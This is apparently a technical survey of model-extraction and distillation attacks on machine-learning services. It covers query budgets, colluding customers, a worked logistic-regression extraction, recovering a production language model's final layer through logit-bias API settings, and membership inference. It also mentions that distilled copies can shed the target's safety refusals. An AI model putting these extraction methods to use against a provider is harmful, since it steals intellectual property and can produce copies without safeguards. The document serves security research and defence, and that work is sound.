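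Withholding the probabilities has a less predictable effect on the copying of neural networks. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) compares copies trained on the target's full list of probabilities with copies trained on its top answer alone. With only the top answer, the accuracy of the copy fell from 54.8 to 18.0 per cent for a model that sorted birds into 200 species, but only from 92.4 to 91.6 per cent for a model that recognized 43 kinds of traffic sign. Atli and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more when there are 200 possible answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell from 71.1 to 53.6 per cent for the copy of a model with only ten classes.

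Some image services also return an explanation, such as a heat map of the regions that most influenced the answer. The explanation gives an adversary more useful information than probabilities do, but few researchers have studied it.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, assume an attacker who sees only the text that a language-model service returns. The attacker may know from public sources what the service is for and which family the model belongs to, but cannot see the parameters, the private training data or the token probabilities.

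### Two budgets and an interface

*Text only* is still a loose description, because these services have many settings. Alongside the query budget Q and the data budget N, the threat model in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* therefore includes an interface profile P, which has three parts:

- **Input:** what the customer can send besides the prompt, such as standing instructions, a setting for how random the replies should be, or the opening words of the model's own reply.
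- **Processing:** what the provider does to a reply before releasing it, such as filtering it, cutting it short or summarizing the model's reasoning.
- **Output:** what the customer receives, which may include token probabilities or a record of the tools the model used.

The access customers get differs between companies and changes over time. DeepSeek lets customers write the opening words of a reply, while Anthropic removed that option with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Token probabilities were once widely available, but many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. A result from last year's interface may therefore not apply to this year's. In the paper's own tests, changing the assumed access changed the conclusion about a defence.

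The query budget and the prompt budget need separate figures because they run out for different reasons. Suppose a company can pay for 10,000 queries but has only 2,000 good prompts, meaning problems that draw out the skill it wants to copy. It can reuse prompts, for example by sending each one five times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the replies will differ and each may teach the student something, but the student will still have seen only 2,000 problems. A competitor with 10,000 good prompts can send each one once and get the same number of replies for the same price, covering five times as many problems. A study that reported only "10,000 queries" would not distinguish between these two attackers.

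An extra query costs between a fraction of a cent and a few cents, while an extra good prompt may take an expert an hour to write. The provider can partly control Q through prices, quotas and rate limits, but has no comparable control over the prompts a customer has already collected.

In the hospital example N hardly limits the rival, because it can invent as many patients as it likes and still recover θ.

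The scheme doesn't count anything the attacker does on its own computers, including training the student model, toward the attacker's budget. This makes sense for testing a defence, since the provider can't limit the attacker's computing, but it is less helpful for judging who could afford an attack. The scheme also counts prompts without rating their quality, and it doesn't record what the student model had already learned before the attack. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that these omissions matter a great deal.

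### What the adversary knew beforehand

A rival who uses algebra to extract a model benefits most from knowing the model's type. If unsure, the rival can collect one set of answers, try each likely type, and keep the one that best predicts answers held back for testing. Tramèr and colleagues call this "extract-and-test" and used it to fill gaps in Amazon's documentation. A wrong first guess takes extra computing time but no further queries.

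Knowing the target's exact design matters less with neural networks. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tested 180 attack configurations against each of three image classifiers, and in every one the attacker saw only the predicted labels. The classifiers sorted small pictures into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and were trained on 50,000 pictures from a standard collection called CIFAR-10. When the target was a ResNet-34 network, a copy with the smaller ResNet-18 design agreed with it on 82.5 per cent of test pictures after 1,000 queries, while a copy with the identical design agreed on only 78.7 per cent. With 45,000 queries, the identical design did slightly better than the smaller one. A small network is easier to train on few examples, which seems to have outweighed any benefit from matching the target.

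The choice of pictures made a larger difference. With 10,000 queries, the ResNet-18 copy agreed with the same target on 91.0 per cent of test pictures when the adversary sent pictures from the target's own training set, 84.7 per cent when it sent pictures of the same kinds of object from another collection, and 73.4 per cent when it sent computer-generated pictures.

Because such choices affect the result, two published attacks are comparable only if they assume the same knowledge. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by these assumptions. They distinguished four kinds of data (the same kind as the target's, related, unrelated, or no real data), three kinds of answer (labels, probabilities or explanations), and whether the copy had the same architecture as the target, which gives 24 scenarios. No scenario contained more than 11 papers, and a quarter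 contained none. Most of the papers never stated a threat model, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to reconstruct it from the experiments. In some papers that did state one, the experiments did not follow it.

The survey also identifies a kind of knowledge that earlier work had overlooked, the public model from which a copy starts. Most people who build an image classifier download a network already trained to recognize everyday objects from ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs, and adjust it to their task. An adversary can do the same, and may then need far fewer answers from the target. Of the 47 papers, 29 did not mention how the copy had started.

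Language-model experiments involve a similar head start. Liu and colleagues compared six attacks, giving each the same target, the same student and normally 1,000 queries. They found that the ranking depended on how success was measured. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the student began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. The student could already follow instructions, so the attacker needed to teach it only what it lacked.

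### How much of the copy comes from the target?

Knockoff nets, an attack published in 2019, seemed to need very little prior knowledge. The adversary sends many assorted photographs to an image classifier without knowing what it is for, and trains a copy on the probabilities it returns. Atli and colleagues repeated the attack on five classifiers, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs as queries. The copies reached between 75 and 97 per cent of their targets' accuracy. The copy of the traffic-sign classifier was among the best, although ImageNet has no categories for the signs that classifier recognises.

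However, the targets and the copies had all started as public ResNet-34 networks trained on ImageNet. Atli and colleagues then attacked two smaller networks trained from scratch. The traffic-sign copy reached 59 per cent of its target's accuracy, down from 97, and the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 73 per cent, down from 93. These targets differed from the earlier ones in architecture as well as training, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from losing the common starting point.

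A pre-trained copy can closely match a target trained from scratch if the adversary has suitable pictures. In the 180-configuration study, a pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 91.7 per cent agreement with a small network trained from scratch, using 45,000 pictures from the target's training set. Together, the two studies suggest that suitable inputs can make up for a different starting point. Unsuitable inputs produce much worse copies. When Atli and colleagues queried the classifiers of birds, traffic signs and everyday objects with retina scans, their copies were between 3.9 and 41.9 per cent accurate.

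Shafran and colleagues tried to measure how much the adversary's own data contribute to the copy's accuracy. They gave a simulated attacker a random share of the target's training inputs, without the correct answers, and let it query the target only about those inputs. The target, a CIFAR-10 classifier, was 95.5 per cent accurate. With a tenth of the training pictures the copy reached 79.2 per cent, and with half it reached 92.1 per cent. On MNLI, a language task about how pairs of sentences relate, the same shares gave copies that were 77.9 and 81.9 per cent accurate, compared with 83.6 per cent for the target.

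They then let the attacker send other material too, up to a total equal to the size of the training set. This helped a lot when the attacker had only 1 per cent of the training pictures, but raised the copy's accuracy by at most 1.4 per cent when the attacker had half of them.

In another test, Shafran and colleagues trained one copy on the target's probabilities, one on its labels, and one on the correct labels that came with the dataset. The three performed almost equally well and learned at about the same speed. The target's answers gave the attacker little more than a person labeling the same pictures could have provided, so the researchers call the target a "labeling oracle". They argue that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat of extraction, because the attacker still has to find the inputs.

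This seems right for pictures of cats and trucks, which anyone can label, but it applies less well to the hospital example. If the rival has the measurements of several thousand patients but no diagnoses, it needs a labeling oracle. Shafran and colleagues accept that medical data may have no cheaper source of labels. Their experiments also cover only classifiers. A language model can write out the steps of a difficult proof, which a company can't easily buy from people who label pictures for a few cents each.

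An adversary with no suitable inputs has to search for them, and random search is impractical. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image has about a one in ten million chance of falling in the region relevant to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The rival's invented patients work only because a logistic regression applies the same formula to every input, so an absurd patient reveals as much about the weights as a real one. A neural network may behave differently on absurd inputs. To test the effect of such behavior, Shafran and colleagues modified their targets to give consistent but false answers to unfamiliar inputs. In most settings, attackers with little data of their own lost much of the benefit of the extra queries, and some would have done better without them.

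Attacks that use no real data and generate their own inputs have usually needed millions of queries. The 180-configuration study reduced this to 10,000 and reached 78.6 per cent agreement with the target. Most earlier attacks that generated their inputs and saw only labels reached accuracies between about 70 and 88 per cent, using from just over one million to 20 million queries.

This attack used data that other people had collected to train public models, so describing it as an attack without data is generous. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on a vast number of real images, and the copy started from a network trained on ImageNet. Such models help more with some subjects than others. An adversary can download a model that generates convincing pictures of trucks, but may not find one that generates convincing blood counts for patients with a particular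 disease.

### What the attack costs

An attack is worth the money if it costs less than building a similar model honestly. Shafran and colleagues compare the two costs for CIFAR-10. Pictures of everyday objects cost almost nothing to collect, and Amazon's labeling service charged four cents each, so labeling the full set of 60,000 costs $2,400. An attacker that sends 20 million generated pictures must therefore pay less than 0.012 cents per query to save money. At Amazon's 2016 price of 0.01 cents, the queries would have cost $2,000, just under the cost of labeling. At the diagnostic firm's price, they would cost $10,000.

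An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable pictures could pay up to 80 cents per query and still break even. This comparison is too favourable to the attacker because it ignores the quality of the copy. Even with 6,000 pictures, a tenth of the training set, the copy made more than four times as many mistakes as the target.

The rival would pay the firm's service $1.50 to diagnose 3,000 patients, far less than a doctor would charge to examine one. The rival's main expense would be obtaining the 3,000 sets of measurements.

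The number of queries alone is a poor guide to an attack's difficulty, so Oliynyk and colleagues suggest comparing it with the size of the target's training set. Most attacks that use real pictures need no more than one query per training example, while those that generate millions of pictures use a hundred or more. Oliynyk and colleagues also warn that the query budget reported in a paper is only an upper limit, and that the copy may have stopped improving long before the attacker reached it.

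### Customers who pool their queries

A limit on each customer's queries works only if customers act alone. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) defines the adversary as either one user or a group of users who share their answers. The paper presents a monitor for decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of simple tests, such as whether a patient is over sixty. For each account, the monitor tracks the range of inputs its queries have covered and estimates what share of the tree the account holder could reconstruct.

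Kesarwani and colleagues simulated ten users who attacked the same decision tree at once. In one test, after 1,000 queries from each, the best-informed single user had learned 28 per cent of the tree by the monitor's estimate. Three users who pooled their answers had learned 51 per cent, and five had learned 69 per cent. A firm that checked each account separately against a 50 per cent threshold would have raised no alarm.

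Five users together sent five times as many queries as one user but learned only about two and a half times as much, because their queries overlapped. Accomplices who divided the tree among themselves beforehand could presumably learn more. The rival could also do this alone by registering as five different clinics.

Checking every group quickly becomes impractical, since a service with 1,000 customers has more than eight trillion possible groups of five. The monitor therefore starts with the best-informed account and repeatedly adds the account that would most increase the combined knowledge. This finds the group that could have learned the most together, but it can't show that the members have ever been in contact, and five busy clinics with different kinds of patient might look much the same as five colluding customers.

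### Adversaries who trade results

The members of a colluding group may also have different goals. Duddu and colleagues define collusion as explicit coordination in which one attack produces something that improves another. In their example, one adversary wants to fool a model and sends it slightly altered inputs until it gives a wrong answer. That adversary keeps the successful input and usually discards the other queries and answers, which a second adversary can use as training data to copy the model. The two can share the cost of the queries, or one can sell them to the other.

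In the hospital example, the first adversary might be a fraudster looking for measurements that make a healthy person appear ill. If the rival buys the answers the fraudster discarded, it can use them to help build a copy of the model without sending any queries from its own account. The firm would then underestimate what the rival knows if it relied on its own records.

Duddu and colleagues list four things that one customer's attack can supply to another's: better data, a closer match to the kind of data the model was trained on, a model that behaves like the target, and knowledge of the target's architecture. When one attack produces something that another requires, they predict that the two adversaries could usefully collude. They made similar predictions about people who tamper with a model during training. They tested five combinations that earlier researchers had not explored, and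 the results supported the predictions, which shows that such collusion could work technically. Their evidence that criminals might collude this way comes from other fields, such as markets where thieves sell stolen personal data to identity fraudsters.

When the collusion involves tampering, the accomplice has access that no customer has. Someone who can add records to the training set may choose them so that the finished model's behavior on its training records differs more from its behavior on other records. A customer can then more easily tell whether a certain patient was in the hospital group's data. The customer's access and budget have not changed, so a threat model that describes only the customer would miss this danger.

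## What does an adversary who wants the model try to obtain?

The rival and the fraudster can pay for the same queries, but they need different copies of the model. The rival wants a copy that diagnoses patients well. The fraudster wants to know which measurements the firm's model gets wrong, so a copy that corrected those mistakes would be useless for fraud. Some kinds of copy take a few dozen queries to make, while no known attack can produce others.

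### Motives for copying

The simplest motive is to avoid fees. A clinic that expects to make thousands of queries can pay for enough to build a copy of the model, then use the copy for free. For a logistic regression with d inputs, Tramèr and colleagues put the break-even point at d + 1 queries. Any clinic with more than thirty-one patients would therefore save on fees by extracting the diagnostic firm's thirty-input model.

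A competitor wants to sell the copy's answers or improve its own product. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of language models, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* covers what Anthropic said each company wanted. Anthropic said MiniMax, which accounted for most of the exchanges, was after coding and the use of software tools. Such a competitor wants particular skills and may not care about the rest of the model.

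Other adversaries study a model to evade it. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test messages on it in private and send only one that gets through. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call copying for gain "theft" and copying to prepare for another attack "reconnaissance". Reconnaissance includes copying a model to help recover information about its training data.

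### Three targets

Jagielski and colleagues define three goals for these adversaries. In the table, y is the correct answer for an input x, f(x) is the target model's answer, and f̂(x) is the copy's answer.

| Target | What the adversary tries to achieve | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | The highest possible probability that f̂(x) = y, for cases from the real task | Someone avoiding fees or competing |
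| Fidelity | The highest possible probability that f̂(x) = f(x), for the inputs the adversary cares about | Someone evading the model |
| Functional equivalence | f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible x | Someone who wants to examine how the model works inside |

Suppose the diagnostic model misjudges 10 out of 100 patients. A copy that diagnoses all 100 correctly has a task accuracy of 100 per cent but a fidelity of 90 per cent. Another copy repeats eight of the ten mistakes and makes no others, so its task accuracy is 92 per cent and its fidelity is 98 per cent. The rival would prefer the first copy, and the fraudster would prefer the second. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the same distinction with a drawing of points on either side of a line.

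The match between motives and targets has exceptions. If an insurer paid for treatment only when the firm's model gave a probability above 50 per cent, a clinic trying to save fees would need fidelity, because it would have to predict the model's answer even when that answer was wrong.

The choice between task accuracy and fidelity often makes little difference on ordinary inputs. The two can differ only on inputs the target gets wrong, so the gap between them can't exceed the target's error rate. Jagielski and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.75 per cent accurate. After 4,000 queries, their copy was 93.29 per cent accurate and agreed with the target on 93.99 per cent of test images. But the two figures can be far apart on the inputs an evader uses, which are altered to produce mistakes.

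For most neural networks, an adversary can't obtain an exact copy of the parameters θ from answers alone. Many networks contain units that output zero when the sum of their inputs is negative and pass positive sums on unchanged. Doubling all the numbers going into such a unit and halving the weights on its output leaves the network's answers the same. No query can distinguish the two versions, so functional equivalence is the most an adversary can hope for. In a logistic regression, any change to the parameters changes some answers, so a functionally equivalent copy has the same parameters as the original.

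### Two measures of disagreement

Tramèr and colleagues judged their copies by two error rates. Let d(f(x), f̂(x)) be 0 if the target and the copy give x the same label and 1 if they differ. Let T be a set of test records like those that trained the target, and U a set of inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible values. Then

R_test = (1/|T|) Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)), summed over x in T

R_unif = (1/|U|) Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)), summed over x in U

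Neither formula contains the correct answer y, so both measure fidelity. As Tramèr and colleagues note, a copy can be more accurate than its target and still have a high R_test.

R_unif, measured on 10,000 uniformly drawn inputs, comes closer to testing functional equivalence but can't establish it, because the sample may miss a small region where the models disagree. This happened with a decision tree for detecting spam. One version of the attack produced a copy that agreed with the tree on 100 per cent of uniform inputs but on only 87.2 per cent of test emails, presumably because real emails fall in a small part of the input range that a uniform sample seldom reaches.

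For models that return probabilities, Tramèr and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each class. By this measure, two models can differ slightly even when they always choose the same label.

### One extraction, worked in full

Take a logistic regression with only two inputs, so that x = (x₁, x₂):

f(x) = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

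The owner's parameters are w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5. The adversary knows the formula but not these three numbers. It sends three queries, and the service returns each score p to three decimal places. As with the diagnostic model, ln(p/(1 − p)) turns each score into a linear equation.

| Query x | Score p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | β = 0.498 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | w₁ + β = 2.498 |
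| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | w₂ + β = −0.498 |

The query (0, 0) gives β directly. Subtracting β from the other two results gives w₁ = 2.000 and w₂ = −0.996. For (1, 1), an input the adversary never sent, the target's probability is 0.8176 and the copy's is 0.8179.

The small errors come from rounding the scores. The copy has very high fidelity, but these errors keep it from being quite functionally equivalent. When x₂ = 0, for example, the target changes its label at x₁ = −0.25 and the copy at x₁ = −0.249, so they disagree on inputs between those values. Scores with six decimal places would bring every parameter to within about 0.00001 of its true value.

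Three queries are enough only if they do not all lie on one line. If the adversary had sent (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), it would have learned w₁ and β but nothing about w₂, because x₂ is zero in all three. In general, the d + 1 vectors (x, 1), each an input with a 1 appended for the constant β, must be linearly independent. Inputs chosen at random nearly always meet this condition. The adversary can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in one batch.

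The number of queries needed does not depend on the size of the training set. Three queries recover the model whether the owner trained it on three hundred records or three million. Tramèr and colleagues took 109 queries to extract a model of people's incomes built from a dataset of 48,842 records with 108 inputs. They took 113 to extract a model of mushrooms built from only 8,124 records, but with 112 inputs. Spending more on data collection therefore does not make this attack harder.

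### What the 2016 attacks recovered

Tramèr and colleagues extracted several kinds of model, some on live services and some on their own computers.

| Target | Where | Queries | Agreement on tested inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regressions | Own computer | 41 on average | 100% |
| Ten-class logistic regression (handwritten digits) | Amazon | 650 | 100% |
| Two-class logistic regression (incomes), with preprocessing | Amazon | 1,485 | 100% |
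| Decision tree (credit records) | BigML | 1,150 | 100% |
| Decision tree (a survey about steak) | BigML | 4,013 | 100% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | Own computer | 11,125 | Over 99.9% |

The digit model had 64 inputs and a separate set of 65 parameters for each of the ten digits, which makes 650 unknowns. Its equations are not linear, so Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically, with the same kind of search used to train such a model. The attack on Amazon took 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

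Decision trees need another method because their scores jump instead of changing smoothly. Each path through a tree's tests ends at a leaf, and BigML's confidence score usually differed from leaf to leaf, so Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf. Suppose a 50-year-old patient reaches a certain leaf, and the score changes when the attacker sets the age to 0 or to 100. By repeatedly halving the range on each side of 50, the attacker might find that the changes come at 40 and 60, which reveals two of the tree's tests. The attacker then repeats the search for the other measurements and for every new leaf.

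BigML also accepted queries with missing values. It followed the tree until it needed a missing value and returned the result at that point, which let an attacker read the tree from the top down. In the steak tree, 193 leaves shared only 28 distinct scores, and an attack with complete queries missed some leaves. An attack that also used incomplete queries copied the tree perfectly.

The neural network had 2,225 unknown parameters. With half as many queries as parameters, the copy agreed with the network on 98.2 per cent of test records and 94.3 per cent of uniform inputs. With five queries per parameter, both figures exceeded 99.9 per cent. The numerical search can find a solution that fits the collected answers but does not match the network everywhere, and the additional queries reduced that risk.

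These attacks are ten years old, and their targets were tiny by today's standards. But they recovered entire models, which no published attack has done with a full-size language model.

### Training a copy or calculating the weights

For larger networks, adversaries usually save the target's answers and train a copy on them. Jagielski and colleagues tested how faithful such a copy can be under ideal conditions, giving the attacker the exact training set and training procedure of a target that classified pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the target on about 93.4 per cent of test pictures. On pictures altered to cause mistakes, agreement fell to about 67 per cent, and on uniformly random inputs to about 60 per cent.

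The copy and the target disagreed because training starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order. When Jagielski and colleagues gave the copy the same starting parameters and order as the target, agreement on test pictures rose only to 93.7 per cent, because graphics processors do not perform every calculation the same way each time. A copy like this would be good enough for the rival, but a fraudster who used it to design deceptive inputs would be misled about a third of the time.

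For small networks, Jagielski and colleagues could calculate the weights instead. If an attacker changes the input steadily in one direction, the network's output changes at a steady rate, except at points where one of its units switches on or off. The attacker searches for these points and measures the slope on either side of each one. The difference between the slopes gives the weights leading into that unit. Once attackers have the weights of every unit, they can work out the final layer with algebra. The method worked on networks with one hidden layer, provided the service returned very precise raw scores. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) extended it to deeper networks.

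Some networks are impossible to recover in practice with any attack of this kind. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks with 3k hidden units take roughly p^k queries to recover, where p is the number of values each input can take. Such a network can return zero everywhere except in one tiny region, which the attacker has to find by trial. With 256 possible values per input and k = 10, that takes more than 10²⁴ queries. The proof concerns specially constructed networks, so it doesn't show that the networks companies train are safe.

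### Part of a production language model

Calculating weights from kinks fails on language models because their inputs are tokens, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount, and because the models are far larger and contain components that the method can't handle. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to recover one layer.

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The layers before the last one reduce a prompt p to a list of h numbers, g(p), where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token:

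logits = W · g(p)

In LLaMA 7B, a model whose parameters are public, the width h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The 32,000 logits are computed from only 4,096 numbers, so they can't vary independently. If h were 2, the logits for any prompt would be a weighted sum of the logits for two sufficiently different prompts. An attacker can therefore find h by sending random prompts and counting how many answers arrive before new ones are just combinations of old ones. For Pythia 1.4B, another public model, the method gave 2,047, and the true width is 2,048.

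From the same answers, the attacker obtains W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. Part of the uncertainty about G is unavoidable, because adjusting the earlier layers could cancel out a change to W and leave the model's answers the same.

OpenAI's service returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens rather than logits. It also let customers add a bias to any token's logit, for instance to make a word less likely to appear. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. They then subtracted the bias to get the four tokens' logits relative to that reference token. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models.

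| Model | Width h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had found the same weakness independently. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries.

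After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The attack was about ten times cheaper when a customer could use the bias setting and see log probabilities in the same query, so one possible remedy is to forbid that combination. However, an attacker with only the bias setting can still work out a token's logit by raising the token's bias until the model outputs it and noting the amount required.

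Earlier attacks through the bias setting recovered only the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that rounding reveals the constant. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the effect of a small bias depends on the size of the logit it is added to. Under their assumptions about the arithmetic, at most 52 queries recover a pair of logits exactly, and an attacker who already knows all the differences can then calculate every other logit for that prompt.

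An attacker with W · G still can't run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to recover the layer before it. The layer's width gives some indication of the model's total size, which companies often keep secret. The researchers left open whether attacks of this kind threaten developers more than distillation already does.

### A capability without the parameters

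Distillation can give a competitor a language model's skills without any of its parameters. *DistillGuard* measured how close a student model came to its teacher in an ordinary case. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, has 14 billion parameters. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has half as many and was trained on the teacher's replies to 10,000 prompts. The student solved 67.8 per cent of competition mathematics problems, while the teacher solved 78.4 per cent. The student passed 91.5 per cent of programming tests and scored 8.20 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 98.8 per cent and 8.44 for the teacher.

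These figures overstate what the student took from the teacher, since it was a capable model before the experiment began. A fairer measure is the share of the original gap that training closed:

(student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) applied this measure to very small students that processed text on a device. In summarisation, the students closed 92 per cent of the gap in length but only 12 per cent of the gap in faithfulness to the source.

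The measure also leads to a different reading of a comparison with a commercial teacher. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained students on about 200,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Some students only imitated the replies. Others were then trained against a second model that classified replies as the student's or the teacher's, and were rewarded when it mistook their replies for the teacher's. The teacher scored 51.7 on a test of chat replies graded by another OpenAI model. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

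| Student | Before | After imitation | After the contest | Gap closed by imitation / contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 29% / 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 17% / 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 35% / 124% |

The largest student slightly outscored GPT-5-Chat, but it started only 1.7 points behind, and the ratio is unreliable when the gap is so small. A free model with 3 billion parameters scores 45.8 on this test and GPT-5-Chat scores 51.7, so the test probably doesn't measure much of what separates them. The result is good evidence that a student can learn to chat in a way a grader likes as much as the teacher's, but weak evidence that it has acquired the teacher's other abilities.

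Student models come closest to matching their teachers on narrow tasks. In *StepGap* (2026), a student with 7 billion parameters learned to detect missing evidence in chains of reasoning. It achieved 87 per cent of its teacher's score after $8 of queries and two hours of training on one processor. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), a student used the combined scores of five proprietary models to learn to predict which sentences in a document will hold readers' attention. It retained 90 per cent of their combined ability, enough to match the best of the five. A company that needs only one such skill may have little reason to want the rest of the model.

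Two students trained on the same language model can also have similar skill but very different fidelity. Liu and colleagues trained one student on the target's full replies and another on only the final answers from those replies. Their average accuracy on six standard tests was almost equal, at 61.10 and 61.05 per cent. On a measure of how closely their replies resembled the target's, where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.337 and 0.073. More queries did not reliably improve either skill or resemblance. When Liu and colleagues raised the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries, the student trained on full replies was no more accurate and resembled the target less.

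A competitor may prefer low fidelity in some respects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, warns that a copy can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Someone who trains a student model only for task accuracy does not need to copy the target's refusals.

Building a leading model takes more than a good set of replies. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, such replies serve mostly as starting material, and the larger gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that finding good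 prompts is now often harder than getting replies. Both writers build models and use distillation, but their claims are based on professional judgement rather than measurement.

They also allow for large gains where a company is far behind. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

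Whether a competitor can overtake a rival's model by training on its outputs is disputed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that such training mainly helps a company catch up, although catching up may make it easier to get ahead later by other means. Interconnects rejects the stronger claim that distillation can never take a company past its teacher. It notes that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of this to skilful distillation from Opus. But Anthropic had full access to Opus's parameters and training methods, while an outside competitor has only the model's replies.

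## How does wanting the training data differ from wanting the model?

Suppose a life insurer registers as a clinic with the diagnostic service. It has medical examination results for a man applying for a policy, and it wants to know whether the hospital group ever treated him. Like the rival, the insurer can only send measurements and read probabilities, but it wants to learn about the training set D, whereas the rival wants the function f. The insurer has nobody to diagnose, so even a perfect copy of the model would be useless to it.

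*Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey of attempts to reconstruct training data, separates the two aims in the same way. Stealing a model threatens its functionality and its owner's intellectual property but does not in itself reconstruct anyone's private records.

### Five attacks on data

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, collected the definitions that researchers had used for attacks on training data and rewrote them in a common form. The main attacks are these:

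| Attack | What the adversary tries to learn | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a given record, or any record of a given person, was in D | Did the hospital group treat this applicant? |
| Attribute inference | The missing part of a record in D, given the rest | The insurer has a patient's measurements and wants the diagnosis |
| Property inference | A statistic about the training data as a whole | What share of the records come from women? |
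| Model inversion | What examples of a certain class look like | What does a patient with the disease look like to the model? |
| Training-data extraction | Passages of training text that a generative model will reproduce | A language model trained on doctors' notes prints one of them |

Model inversion is the hardest to define. *ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a common method for images, which starts with random noise and alters it until the model assigns it to the chosen class with very high confidence. The result may resemble a particular person if the class is that person's face, but it is more like a composite of many patients if the class is "has the disease". The method normally needs the parameters θ, and a version that uses only queries works less well.

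Other researchers use "model inversion" for guessing a missing attribute of anyone in the population, including people who were never in D. The firm's model might help the insurer estimate the diagnosis of a man the hospital group had never seen. Salem and colleagues consider it debatable whether this violates anyone's privacy, since the model may have learned a general medical pattern and nothing about him.

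### Membership inference as a game

Salem and colleagues define each attack as a game, a device from cryptography. For membership inference, a referee and an adversary play as follows:

1. The referee draws m records at random from a population to form the training set D.
2. The referee tosses a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
3. On heads, the referee picks a record z at random from D. On tails, the referee draws a fresh z from the population.
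4. The referee trains a model on D and gives the adversary the model, the training method, a description of the population, and z.
5. The adversary guesses how the coin landed.

An adversary who ignores the model will be right half the time. The advantage measures how much better it does with the model:

advantage = 2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the adversary correctly calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the probability of a correct guess is the average of the true-positive rate and one minus the false-positive rate. Substituting this into the formula gives

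advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

An insurer that recognised 70 per cent of members but also flagged 20 per cent of non-members would guess correctly 75 per cent of the time, for an advantage of 0.5.

In this version the adversary holds the model. If the adversary is instead a customer, the referee keeps the model and answers the adversary's queries, perhaps up to a fixed number.

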